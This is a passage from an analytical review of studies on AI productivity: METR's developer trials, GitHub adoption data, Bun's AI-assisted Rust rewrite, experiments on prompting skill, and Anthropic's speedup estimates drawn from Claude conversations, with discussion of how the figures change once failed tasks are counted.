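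Two of their other results are indirectly relevant. They ranked the completion times in each group and compared them at each rank. Tasks with AI took longer at nearly every rank, so a few very long tasks do not account for the whole slowdown. They also grouped tasks by how much time developers expected AI to save. AI caused no slowdown where the expected saving was at least a third, and the slowdown grew steadily as the expected saving shrank. The developers were badly wrong about the average effect, but they had some idea of which tasks suited AI, which matters a great deal for METR's next experiment.

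The range of tasks was also narrow. METR asked developers to break up, where possible, any task that would take more than two hours, and one participant described the tasks as a sample "from the small end" of the usual work. Breaking up a large task removes some of its complexity, because someone has already decided what the parts are and how they fit together. AI might have helped or harmed that planning. The trial therefore tested fairly small tasks inside very complex projects, and its result is weak evidence about large tasks.

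### The tasks that developers held back

METR started a new experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 others. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, cover more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. AI reduced the time taken by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more).

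METR calls the new data an unreliable guide to the effect of AI, and both new estimates are consistent with no effect. For the returning group, the estimate went from tasks taking 19% longer with AI to taking 18% less time. By late 2025, many developers were unwilling to work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably reduced participation further. Among those who did take part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI.

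One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. That would be a 90% time saving on the kind of long task at issue in the debate about complexity. This is one person's account, and METR's earlier trial showed how wrong such estimates can be. But developers in that trial could tell which tasks were better suited to AI, so the avoided tasks probably had larger savings than the ones that remained.

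Withholding tasks from an experiment can hide a difference between short and long tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that AI saves 15% on every short task, and 90%, 60%, 20% and 10% on four long ones. The average saving on all four long tasks is 45%. If the developer withholds the two with the largest savings, the average of the other two is 15%, and an experimenter would conclude that length makes no difference. Random assignment does not help, because the developer withheld the tasks before the experimenter could assign them.

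Other problems made the times hard to interpret. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of the no-AI tasks. Some worked on something else while an agent ran, then struggled to say how long the first task had taken. Others produced work of different quality with AI, or wrote more tests and documentation. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low, but it considers the data very weak evidence of how much AI's benefit has grown.

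The new recruits worked on a wider range of code than the returning developers, including smaller and newer projects, yet their estimated time saving was smaller. This runs against the idea that AI helps less on large, old projects. However, the intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance, and the two groups may have withheld different tasks from the study.

### An outside look at the same data

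In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blogger who writes as TFD (2026) used METR's published data to check whether AI helped more on some tasks than on others. TFD estimated a time saving of 6% across all tasks, 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

A task has to be longer than an hour for AI to save an hour on it, so the first group must contain longer tasks on average. The result therefore gives some support to the idea that AI helps more with bigger tasks. But the groups reflect how much developers expected AI to help, not how complex the tasks were. Three hours of tedious renaming would probably fall in the first group, while a subtle bug that takes three hours to fix would probably fall in the second.

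The seven-percentage-point gap is also very uncertain. TFD tried several thresholds and chose one that produced a larger difference, to see how big the effect of the missing tasks might be, and gave no confidence interval. METR's interval for the new developers alone is 24 points wide, so a seven-point gap between two subgroups could easily be due to chance. A more useful analysis would replace the one-hour threshold with the forecast time without AI, although no analysis can recover the tasks that developers never submitted.

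### What people choose to do with AI

People also change their mix of tasks outside experiments once they have AI, which can make AI look more useful than it is. METR surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but when asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

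METR expected such a gap. In its example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive display of some data. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, so the measured speed-up is enormous, but the researcher would never have built it without AI. If complex projects contain more of these optional extras, reported speed-ups will overstate AI's benefit most on those projects.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported gains of tenfold or more in at least two answers. It could see the finished work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

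### Simple code in new projects, complex code in old ones

The most direct evidence that complexity lowers the benefit of AI in programming is observational. Stanford researcher Yegor Denisov-Blanch reports productivity gains of 30–40% on simple work in new projects and 0–10% on complex work in old ones. AI use was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the developers or teams could affect these numbers.

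That contrast also changes two things at once, because complex work in an old project is harder in itself and has to fit code that other people wrote years ago, often for reasons they did not record. The developers in Becker and colleagues' study complained about both. The data run only to early 2025, around the time of METR's first experiment, so the two sources agree partly because they describe the same generation of tools. Neither shows what happened once agents that complete whole tasks on their own became common.

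### Code written and software shipped

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers that later period with records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. This study is also observational. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active on the same date a year earlier, and compared how their output changed over the next 30 weeks. Taking the comparison group from the previous year reduces the risk of undetected AI use in that group.

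They followed three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that edit code while the developer watches, and agents that work alone and hand over a finished set of changes. They measured output at several stages, from lines of code to commits (saved bundles of related changes) to releases (finished versions that people can install). The table gives the increases in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

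| | Lines changed | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Supervised agents | 741% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Independent agents | 658% | 34% | 72% | 14% | not measured |

Adding the rows together, Demirer and colleagues estimate that adopting all three tools increases commits by about 180% and releases by about 30%. Later tools made a much larger difference than autocomplete, but with each tool, most of the extra code did not lead to more releases.

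They explain this with a model in which every stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing changes or deciding what to release. How far a gain carries over depends on how easily one input can replace the other. If AI multiplies the code reaching a stage by A and people do the same amount of work there as before, the output of that stage is multiplied by

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

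Here θ is how heavily the stage depends on incoming code, and ρ reflects how replaceable human effort is. Demirer and colleagues' estimates imply a ρ of −3, so human effort is very hard to replace. If θ is 0.5, doubling the incoming code raises the stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by only 26%, and so does an unlimited supply, because the reviewers have become the bottleneck.

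This is one reason complex work can gain less in percentage terms even if AI is excellent at the hard parts. Peng and colleagues' server was finished when it passed its tests. A real product also has to go through review, integration and release, so a tool that speeds up only the first stage saves a smaller share of the total time. The smaller gains on multi-step tasks in Merali's experiment may be a milder case of the same effect. The limit can shift if AI takes on more of the stages. Independent agents increased the number of pull requests by more than twice as much as the number of commits, because they can create pull requests themselves.

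The size of the decline from code to releases is less certain than its direction. AI tends to write longer code for the same purpose, which inflates the number of lines. Releases are rare, so Demirer and colleagues could measure them only for the minority of developers who had made one in the weeks before adoption. For Claude Code, that was 2,800 of more than 17,000 adopters. The first and last columns therefore describe partly different groups. Of the individual agents, only Claude Code shows a clear increase in releases (29%), while the estimates for GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex are close to zero.

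The large percentages are also a weaker guide to total output than they seem, because each is an average of individual changes. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

People may also adopt a tool just before a busy period. To estimate the resulting bias, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for Docker, a popular programming tool without AI. They found that commits were 23% higher in the long run after people adopted Docker, and they treat this as an upper limit on the bias. Agents raised commits by far more than that, but even half that bias would matter for the 20% rise in releases.

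Newer models seem to have increased the benefit. Among people who adopted Claude Code when it came out, the effect on commits fell at first, levelled off, and then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues also cite data from Cursor, where developers sent agents 44% more messages per week after the model releases of late 2025, mostly for more complex tasks. This suggests that developers thought AI had become worth using on harder work, but it doesn't measure how much time they saved.

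The gains shrink again when software reaches users. More new apps appeared in three of the four marketplaces studied, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. Either the additional apps are not very good or people have not discovered them yet.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

A huge task with a clear target can go very differently from the ones in METR's first trial. Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, with over 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes how AI agents translated its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner wanted the change because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept making Bun crash.

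This is a complex task by the four-question rubric. It requires expertise and the whole of the existing code, and its parts depend on one another. Only the goal is simple, because the new version had to behave exactly like the old one. Bun's test suite was an unusually good way to check this. Its roughly 60,000 tests make more than a million individual checks and work whichever language Bun is written in.

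The job took far more than one obvious request. Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and wrote the result up as a guide. Sumner then ran a trial on three of the 1,448 files. After that, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and two separate copies reviewed each piece of code, looking only for faults. Within minutes of starting on all the files, the copies were interfering with one another's work, and Sumner had to change their instructions. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching for such problems and correcting the process instead of the code.

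Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or roughly 750 working days between them. The work instead took 11 days of one person's attention, a saving of more than 98%. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the saving would be about 85%. Neither figure includes the computing, which would have cost $165,000 at list prices, or the security reviews and repairs that followed.

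The project had no control group, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. We also hear about this project because it succeeded. The new version is in real use, though. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found signs of it inside an ordinary copy of Claude Code. METR's distinction between speed and value also applies. Sumner writes that the team would never have done the translation by hand, so the alternative was to keep fixing crashes one at a time. The benefit is therefore how much better the new version is than the old one would have been with those fixes.

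Sumner lists 19 faults that the translation introduced and the tests missed, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction sat inside a safety check that Zig always runs but Rust leaves out of finished versions. Subtle errors like these make AI's work on complex tasks laborious to check, although 19 is a small number for a program of this size.

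In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely argues that a team hoping to repeat the rewrite would need an extremely thorough set of tests and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. Becker and colleagues listed a developer's deep knowledge of a large, mature project among the reasons AI slowed people down. Sumner had such knowledge too, but used it to direct and check the agents on a job too big for anyone to do quickly by hand. Sumner also used an AI model more than a year newer, so we can't tell from this one case how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the clear target.

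## Experiments on prompting, iteration and the use of advice

Sumner's rewrite of Bun took hours of planning with Claude and days of correcting the process. One explanation for smaller gains on complex tasks is that they demand this sort of effort, which most people lack the skill or patience for. No experiment has tested the whole explanation, because none has varied task complexity and prompting skill together. The experiments that test parts of it suggest that better prompts can help, but that they don't help more when the goal is vague. Some people also seem to gain less from AI because they act on the wrong suggestions, which better prompting might not fix.

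### Copying a picture and designing a logo

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2026), Jahani, Manning and colleagues measured how much of the gain from a better AI model comes from the model itself and how much from people changing their prompts to suit it. They used two OpenAI image generators, DALL-E 2 and the newer DALL-E 3. In December 2023, they asked 1,893 people to each reproduce one of 15 pictures as closely as possible. Participants had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned a bonus worth twice the basic payment.

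The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote every prompt without the person knowing. None of these systems remembered earlier prompts, so each prompt had to describe the whole picture. Software scored how similar each image was to the target. The same prompt produces a different image each time, so the researchers generated ten images per prompt and averaged their scores.

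People with DALL-E 3 made closer copies and wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To find out whether the new prompts had helped, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 and split the gain in two:

total gain = (old prompts on DALL-E 3 − old prompts on DALL-E 2) + (new prompts on DALL-E 3 − old prompts on DALL-E 3)

The old prompts are those that DALL-E 2 users wrote, and the new prompts are those that DALL-E 3 users wrote. Changing only the model raised similarity by 0.0084, and changing only the prompts raised it by 0.0079, so adapted prompts accounted for about 48% of the gain. The new prompts gave no clear advantage on DALL-E 2, which suggests that the extra detail helped only when the model could use it.

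In the summer of 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with an open-ended task, in which 1,857 people designed a logo from a short brief. One brief described a family-owned brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley in its logo. An AI model compared millions of pairs of logos and judged which logo in each pair better met the brief.

| | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
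|---|---|---|
| Gain from DALL-E 3 over DALL-E 2 | 0.19 SD | 0.57 SD |
| Share due to the better model | 51% | 93% |
| Share due to adapted prompts | 48% | 7% |
| Effect of automatic rewriting on the gain | 58% smaller | no clear change |

Jahani and colleagues conclude that prompt adaptation matters much more when a task has a fixed target. The contrast is weaker than the shares of 48% for copies and 7% for logos suggest, because the logo share is small partly because the better model improved logos so much. Adapted prompts added about 0.09 SDs to the copies and 0.04 SDs to the logos, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even the gap between the two shares is only borderline significant, since the published p-values imply standard errors of about 21 percentage points for the copy share and 4 points for the logo share.

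Still, the result does not support the suggestion by Haslberger and colleagues that ambiguous tasks demand more skill at prompting. If anything, it suggests they demand less. Someone copying a picture can see what is missing and describe it, whereas many different logos would satisfy the same brief. But both tasks are simple under the four-question rubric, since only the logo's open goal gets a "yes". The comparison therefore covers goal ambiguity, but not linked parts or scattered information.

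The experiment also had no group without AI, so the 48% is a share of the benefit of upgrading, not of using AI. Someone who wrote equally poor prompts for both models would add nothing to that figure, however much the prompts harmed the results.

Automatic prompt rewriting, which was meant to spare people the work of prompting, removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage on the copying task (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). GPT-4 often added details that were not in the target picture, and people could not correct the rewritten prompts because they never saw them. On the logos, rewriting improved results by an estimated 3%, which could easily be chance. Rewritten prompts are therefore not a reliable substitute for the user's own, at least when only the user knows exactly what the result should look like.

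### The edit that took the most prompts

A trial of design software found no sign that repeated prompting used up the benefit of AI, which would have shown as smaller time savings on tasks that needed more prompts. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), Stewart, Anise and colleagues tested Figma Make, an AI tool that creates and edits app designs from written prompts. They recruited 50 professional designers and 50 product managers, who plan products and usually work with designers. A random half of each group could use the tool, and the rest edited the design by hand.

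Everyone attempted three edits to a social media app in the same order: producing a dark version of a post, adding a "Help & Support" option to a menu, and creating a panel of comments that opened when someone clicked an icon. A picture showed what each finished design should look like, and a moderator stopped the clock when the participant's version matched it.

| | Dark version | Menu option | Comment panel |
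|---|---|---|---|
| Average prompts, people with AI | 2.9 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Average time, both groups | 11 min | 10 min | 26 min |
| Time saved with AI, everyone | 1 min (not significant) | 3 min (27%) | 11 min (32%) |
| Time saved, designers | none | 1 min (not significant) | 8 min (26%) |
| Time saved, product managers | 3 min (not significant) | 5 min | 15 min |

The comment panel took twice as many prompts as the menu option, but also about two and a half times as long. AI saved a similar percentage of the time on both, so prompting increased roughly in proportion to the work it replaced. For the designers, AI clearly saved time only on the most complex edit. They could make the other two quickly by hand, which left little time to save.

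These times cover only people who finished. AI raised the completion rate for the comment panel by 20 percentage points, almost entirely because more product managers finished it. Some of those who finished with AI would probably have failed without it and were slower than average, so the 32% may understate the saving. But the comment panel always came last, after people had practised with the tool on two edits. Stewart and colleagues don't report a direct test of whether the savings differed between edits.

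The product managers gained the most, even though most of them had never used Figma's AI features. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that only practised users benefit on harder tasks. But participants had a picture of the target design, which removed most of the uncertainty about what to ask for and let them see at a glance whether an attempt had worked. Real projects rarely begin with such a picture. All four researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool, although an outside firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions.

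### Skill with ChatGPT, and good grades

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, come closest to measuring this skill. They define "AI interaction competence" as the ability to write precise prompts, filter and verify the answers, and refine both over several rounds. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT. The others could use textbooks, videos, other people and anything else except large language models.

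In the exam that followed, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the others 48%. Students with higher competence gained significantly more from ChatGPT. Grades and scores on an earlier test of the subject did not significantly predict who gained. Beginners benefited most if they were also skilled at using AI.

It is unclear how the researchers measured this skill. They list it among students' self-assessments before the study, but later write that they inferred it from behaviour and did not ask students to assess it. The two measures would support different conclusions, because a self-rating might reflect confidence or general experience with computers, while observed behaviour would be more direct evidence of skill.

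The contrast with grades is also less certain than it sounds, because Anand and Idan do not report directly comparing the two relationships. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine dropped out of the group with it, so the groups that sat the exam may no longer have been alike.

The researchers randomly varied the study conditions of the beginners with ChatGPT. One group received a map of the main topics and a suggested order. They averaged 45%, against 38% for beginners without the map, and their scores were less spread out. The map seemed to help most where competence was low. Another group had to study for four hours a day instead of three and averaged 37%, so more time with the chatbot made no detectable difference.

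The evidence for the map's effect is weak, since a difference that large would arise by chance between 5% and 10% of the time. If the effect is real, part of what looks like prompting skill is knowing which questions a subject raises. Someone else can supply those questions in advance, much as in the consulting experiment, where the product assignment was divided into 18 questions.

Anand and Idan recommend 60 to 90 minutes of training in prompting and checking, but they did not test any training, and a shorter course did little for BCG's consultants. They also did not vary task complexity, so their results can't show whether skill with AI matters more on complex work. Their definition of this skill combines asking good questions with judging the answers, so it is unclear which of the two made the difference.

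### Advice for small businesses in Kenya

A trial in Kenya more clearly separates asking for advice from judging it. In 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave a random half of 640 small-business owners a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp (*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*). The other half received links to standard business guides. The owners reported their revenue and profit over about two and a half months. Under the rubric, this kind of work counts as complex.

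Otis and colleagues found that access to the assistant had no significant effect on average. But it lowered performance by nearly 10% for owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median before the trial, and may have raised it by over 15% for the others. After correction for testing several effects at once, the evidence is stronger for the loss (p = 0.02) than for the gain (p = 0.09), and the p-value for the difference between the two groups is 0.02.

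In the first version, from February 2024, Otis and colleagues put the loss at 8% and suggested that weaker owners did worse because they sought help with harder tasks. That explanation would have been direct evidence that AI fails on more complex work. Later that year, the researchers pointed instead to how owners chose and carried out the advice, and the published version keeps this explanation.

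The messages support the change. Both groups asked about similar topics and received similar kinds of advice, and the weaker owners did not use the assistant less:

| | Weaker businesses | Stronger businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to the assistant, median | 9 | 8 |
| Words per question, average | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| Owners describing discounts or advertising, without AI | 41% | 55% |
| Owners describing discounts or advertising, with AI | about 53% | about 50% |

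David Holtz, one of the researchers, argues in a Columbia Business School article that weaker owners were more likely to follow generic tips, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which cost money without solving the underlying problem. Stronger owners tended to pick suggestions that suited their business. The assistant did make weaker owners about 12 percentage points more likely to report discounts or advertising, and it had no such effect on stronger owners.

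However, even without AI, stronger owners were more likely than weaker ones to report discounts or advertising. With the assistant, the two groups reported them about equally often. So discounts and advertising can't be bad choices in general. They may have been wrong for the weaker owners' businesses, or those owners may have carried them out badly. It is unclear which, because owners described their changes only briefly and nobody independently judged whether each change was wise.

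Two of the published conversations show how users can select advice. A milk seller who had lost customers after a price rise asked what else to sell. The assistant suggested other dairy products, and the seller tried them, struggled to find a supplier and reported that customers did not like them. The owner of a fast-food stall asked how to beat nearby competitors and received a similar list of ideas. The owner objected that special dishes would cost more than local customers could pay and that sponsoring community events would take capital. The assistant then offered cheaper versions, such as paper loyalty cards and unusual dishes made from affordable ingredients.

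The stall owner's objection was also a good prompt. Judgement and prompting are hard to separate when knowing what is wrong with an answer helps the user ask a useful next question. But this is one conversation that the researchers picked as an example, and on average weaker owners asked for more detail on the assistant's suggestions slightly more often than stronger owners did.

The trial also made prompting easier than usual. The researchers told everyone to describe their situation in detail and ask follow-up questions. The assistant offered three to five numbered suggestions at a time, and the owner could reply with a number to hear more. Even so, questions averaged only about 14 words in both groups. The trial shows that people who ask in similar ways can get very different results, but if few people wrote detailed prompts, it cannot show what such prompts would have achieved.

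### Debates that nobody could paste

In *When GenAI increases inequality* (2024), Roldán-Monés found a similar split among students in a spoken task. In March and April 2023, 142 undergraduates in Spain took part in competitions where they debated public policy one-on-one, for instance whether the state should set rents. Everyone debated the first round without ChatGPT. A random half then had 20 minutes of training and could use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to prepare for the remaining rounds, while the control group could search the internet. Three experienced debaters or debating teachers scored each recording out of 50.

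ChatGPT raised scores by 2.2% on average, which could easily be chance. Students on merit scholarships improved by 11.8% and the others by an insignificant 1.5%. The pattern was similar when students were split by their first-round scores, as the higher-scoring half gained about 2.4 points and the rest gained nothing. No later version of the paper seems to have appeared.

The scholarship result rests on only about 21 scholarship holders, who made up 13% of the ChatGPT group and 17% of the control group. The split by first-round score is more convincing because it divides the students into halves.

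Roldán-Monés suggests that more able students were better at getting useful information out of ChatGPT and at telling good evidence from bad. With ChatGPT, scholarship students scored higher for the credibility of their evidence, rhetoric, refutation of their opponent and strength of argument, while the others improved only in clarity. This fits the explanation, but it is based on judges' marks, not on what students typed. More able debaters might also get more out of the same notes, by remembering them better or seeing when to use them. Giving everyone identical AI-written notes would remove differences in prompting, so if stronger debaters still gained more, it would have to be because of how they used the notes.

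In the debates, each topic had a side that economic evidence supports and a side that it does not, and the researcher assigned the sides at random. ChatGPT raised scores by 1.7 points when students argued the well-supported side but did not help when they argued the other. Both sides debated under the same rules with the same preparation time, so the format's complexity can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that ChatGPT had better arguments for the well-supported side. The two effects come from separate analyses, though, so the gap between them is uncertain.

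### Varying complexity and skill together

None of these experiments shows that complex tasks gain less because they need better prompting. The Kenyan trial and the debates had no simple task for comparison. Anand and Idan measured skill but gave everyone the same subject to study. The design trial included edits of different complexity, but it neither trained people in prompting nor measured their skill at it. The two image tasks differed mainly in how clear the goal was. Most of the experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed used only simple tasks, so they could not test this explanation.

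A proper test would have people do several simple and several complex tasks, with and without AI, and give a random half of the AI users prompts written and tested by an expert. If AI helps less on complex tasks because people prompt it poorly, the expert prompts should close most of the gap. Another group could get the same prompts and also be told which parts of the AI's answers were wrong. Any further improvement would show how much people's results suffer when they fail to spot the errors themselves.

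Comparing experienced and inexperienced users is a poor substitute for such a test. Long-term Claude users have more successful conversations, for example, but that may be partly because people who find AI useful are more likely to keep using it.

### Do better models need less prompting?

Better models might be expected to understand vague requests and so need fewer rounds of correction. Jahani and colleagues' mathematical model implies something less straightforward. For a task with a best possible result, such as copying a picture, they assume that

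quality = 1 − e^(−θ × s × x)

where θ is how capable the AI model is, s is the user's skill and x is the effort that goes into prompting. If each unit of effort costs k, the best amount of effort is ln(θs ÷ k) ÷ (θs). The table uses invented values, with s = 1 and k = 0.05:

| Capability of the AI model (θ) | Best amount of effort | Resulting quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 3.0 | 0.17 |
| 0.14 | 7.4 | 0.64 |
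| 0.50 | 4.6 | 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 0.95 |

The best amount of effort to put into prompting rises as models improve and then falls. A very weak model can do little with good instructions. A moderately capable one improves enough with careful prompting to justify the effort, while a very capable one does well with less, so more effort adds too little to be worthwhile.

The formula does not include complexity. But if a model is less capable on harder tasks, improving it could reduce the need for prompting on simple tasks and make prompting worthwhile for the first time on complex ones. People would then keep spending time on prompts, but for more ambitious work. The Cursor data that Demirer and colleagues cite fit this pattern, since developers sent agents more messages after the model releases of late 2025, mostly about complex tasks.

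In the image experiments, people wrote prompts about a quarter longer for the better model, on both tasks. This fits the rising part of the curve, if length is a fair measure of effort. However, everyone had to submit at least ten prompts, so the experiments couldn't show whether people with DALL-E 3 would have been satisfied sooner. Both image generators are also now old.

DALL-E 2 users' prompts, when run on DALL-E 3, produced about half of the gain from upgrading to the new model on the copying task and 93% of it on the logo task. People who never changed how they prompted would therefore still have received much of the benefit of the upgrade.

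None of the trials measured how many rounds of prompting people need to reach the same standard with an older and a newer model. METR's pilot with two Claude models came close, but it included only one task. Repeating it with simple and complex tasks, and counting prompts as well as hours, would show whether better models reduce the need for iteration and for which kind of task.

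## Estimates from everyday use of Claude

The largest body of evidence that AI saves more time on complex tasks comes from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. These records are not experimental and have no comparison group working without AI, so Claude estimates how long each task would have taken without it. The results agree with the legal trials of newer tools, in which AI helped most on some of the more complex assignments. However, much of the extra time saved on complex tasks disappears if people have to redo Claude's failures by hand.

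### Claude as the judge

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) introduced the method with 100,000 anonymised conversations. Claude reads each one and estimates how many hours a competent professional would need for the same work, given the right knowledge, background information and tools. It also estimates how many minutes the user spent on the work with Claude, including typing, reading and thinking. The speedup is the first estimate divided by the second, so a task that would take an hour by hand and took ten minutes with Claude has a speedup of 6.

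To check the first estimate, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict how long 1,000 software tasks had taken, using only their titles and descriptions. Its predictions ranked the tasks almost as accurately as the developers' own forecasts (correlations of 0.44 and 0.50 with the recorded times). Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, which would make the difference in speedup between short and long tasks look too small. The check covered only the time without AI on software tasks.

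In *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) applied the method to a million conversations from its chat service Claude.ai and a million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. All the data came from one week in November 2025. Claude also judged whether it had completed each task and how many years of schooling someone would need to understand the user's prompts.

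Anthropic uses schooling as its main measure of complexity. This is similar to the rubric's question about specialist knowledge but leaves out the rubric's other three questions. A one-line question about contract law would score higher than planning a house move for a family of six, even though the parts of the move depend on one another.

### Nine times as fast, or twelve

On Claude.ai, tasks that required a high-school education (12 years of schooling) were sped up by an estimated factor of 9, and tasks that required a college degree (16 years) by a factor of 12. Speedups on the API were higher at every level of education.

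The speedup of 12 on college-level tasks means a third more output per minute than the speedup of 9 on the others, but the time savings are similar. For each hour of work by hand, AI saves 55 minutes (92%) on the college-level tasks and about 53 minutes (89%) on the others. When AI does nearly all the work, a small difference in the remaining time changes the speedup a lot.

The variation in speedup may also come mostly from Claude's guesses about how long the work would take without AI. Anthropic gives figures for requests about developing software and requests about managing everyday life. Claude estimated that users spent about 15 minutes on either kind of task with AI, but that without it the software tasks would take 3.3 hours and the everyday tasks 1.8 hours. If technical language leads Claude to overestimate how long a professional would need, the same conversations will score high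 on both schooling and speedup, even if AI saves no more time on them than on others.

The November estimates suggest that time savings depend less on the expertise a task requires than on how much reading and writing it involves. Claude estimated savings of about 95% for compiling information from reports but only 20% for checking diagnostic images, which experts can do quickly after years of training.

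### What people do after a failure

Claude judged that it succeeded on 66% of college-level tasks and 70% of tasks below high-school level. *New building blocks for understanding AI use* (Anthropic, 2026), a summary of the January report, states that adjusting for success "reduces, but doesn't eliminate" the advantage of complex tasks. Whether this conclusion is right depends on what people do when Claude fails.

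The two groups of requests are useful for testing this because each has a full set of matching figures:

| | Software development | Everyday life |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling needed to understand the prompts | 13.8 years | 9.1 years |
| Estimated time by hand | 198 min | 108 min |
| Estimated time with Claude | 15.8 min | 14.7 min |
| Success rate | 61% | 78% |
| Speedup, ignoring failures | 12.5 | 7.3 |
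| Speedup if people redo failed tasks in full | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Speedup if half the work can be salvaged | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Speedup multiplied by success rate | 7.6 | 5.7 |

The last four rows are calculations from the published averages. If people redo every failed task by hand, the average software task takes 15.8 + 0.39 × 198 = 93 minutes, and the average everyday task takes 14.7 + 0.22 × 108 = 38 minutes. Claude then saves 53% of the time on software tasks and 64% on everyday tasks, so the more complex work no longer has the larger saving.

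If half the work on a failed task is usable, the average times fall to 54 and 27 minutes, and the savings are nearly equal at 73% and 75%. The share of time saved is larger for the software tasks only if people have to redo less than about a third of the work after a failure.

The last row corresponds to one of the adjustments Anthropic used to support its statement, discounting each speedup by the chance of success. This calculation is right if users can keep trying with the same chance of success each time, or can abandon a failed task without losing more time. The software tasks keep much of their advantage under that assumption, which is less realistic if a task is beyond Claude.

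For its economic forecasts, Anthropic uses another adjustment, multiplying the logarithm of the speedup by the success rate. This gives an adjusted speedup of 4.7 for both of these groups. Anthropic also estimates from Claude.ai use how much AI could add to annual US labour productivity growth, and the same adjustment lowers that estimate from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points.

These two groups differ in success rate by 17 percentage points, far more than the four-point gap between the schooling levels, so comparing them may exaggerate how much failures matter. The schooling figures are harder to adjust for failures because the 70% success rate is for tasks below high-school level, while the speedup of 9 is for tasks at high-school level. Suppose the success rate for high-school tasks is between 66% and 70%. If people redo failed tasks in full, Claude saves 55–59% of the time on high-school tasks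 and 58% on college-level tasks. If half the work in failed tasks is usable, it saves 72–74% on high-school tasks and 75% on college-level tasks. In both cases, the more complex tasks have at most a small advantage.

### How quickly success falls with length

Success also fell as tasks got longer. On the API, Claude succeeded on about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and roughly 45% of those that would take five hours or more. The success rate fell to 50% for tasks of about 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, it fell so slowly that Anthropic had to extend the trend line to 19 hours to reach 50%.

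Anthropic suggests that chat users do better than API users on long tasks because they can divide them into steps and correct mistakes along the way. If so, iteration helps preserve the benefit of AI on long tasks. But chat and the API also handle different work, and each API record contains only one request and its answer, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange.

An outside study supports the idea that success falls slowly as tasks get longer. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers rated AI answers to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task from their own fields. They judged 60% of the answers good enough to use without edits. That share fell by about 6.6 percentage points with each tenfold increase in task length, and about half of the job families showed no statistically clear decline.

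Success declines slowly enough with task length that long tasks could still save a larger share of time. Suppose prompting and checking take 12 minutes for a one-hour task, or 20% of the time it takes by hand, and an hour for a ten-hour task, or 10%. The lower share adds ten percentage points to the long task's savings and the extra failures subtract 6.6, so the long task saves about three points more than the short one, even if people redo every failure in full. If prompting and checking take 20% of the time on both, the short task saves the larger share.

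### Eleven minutes of checking

Claude can read a conversation but can't see what the user does afterwards. Anthropic tells it to allow for some relevant work outside the chat, such as running code, but Claude has to guess how long that work took. If each software task needed about 11 extra minutes of checking and the everyday tasks needed none, the software tasks would no longer have a higher speedup than the everyday ones, even before counting failures.

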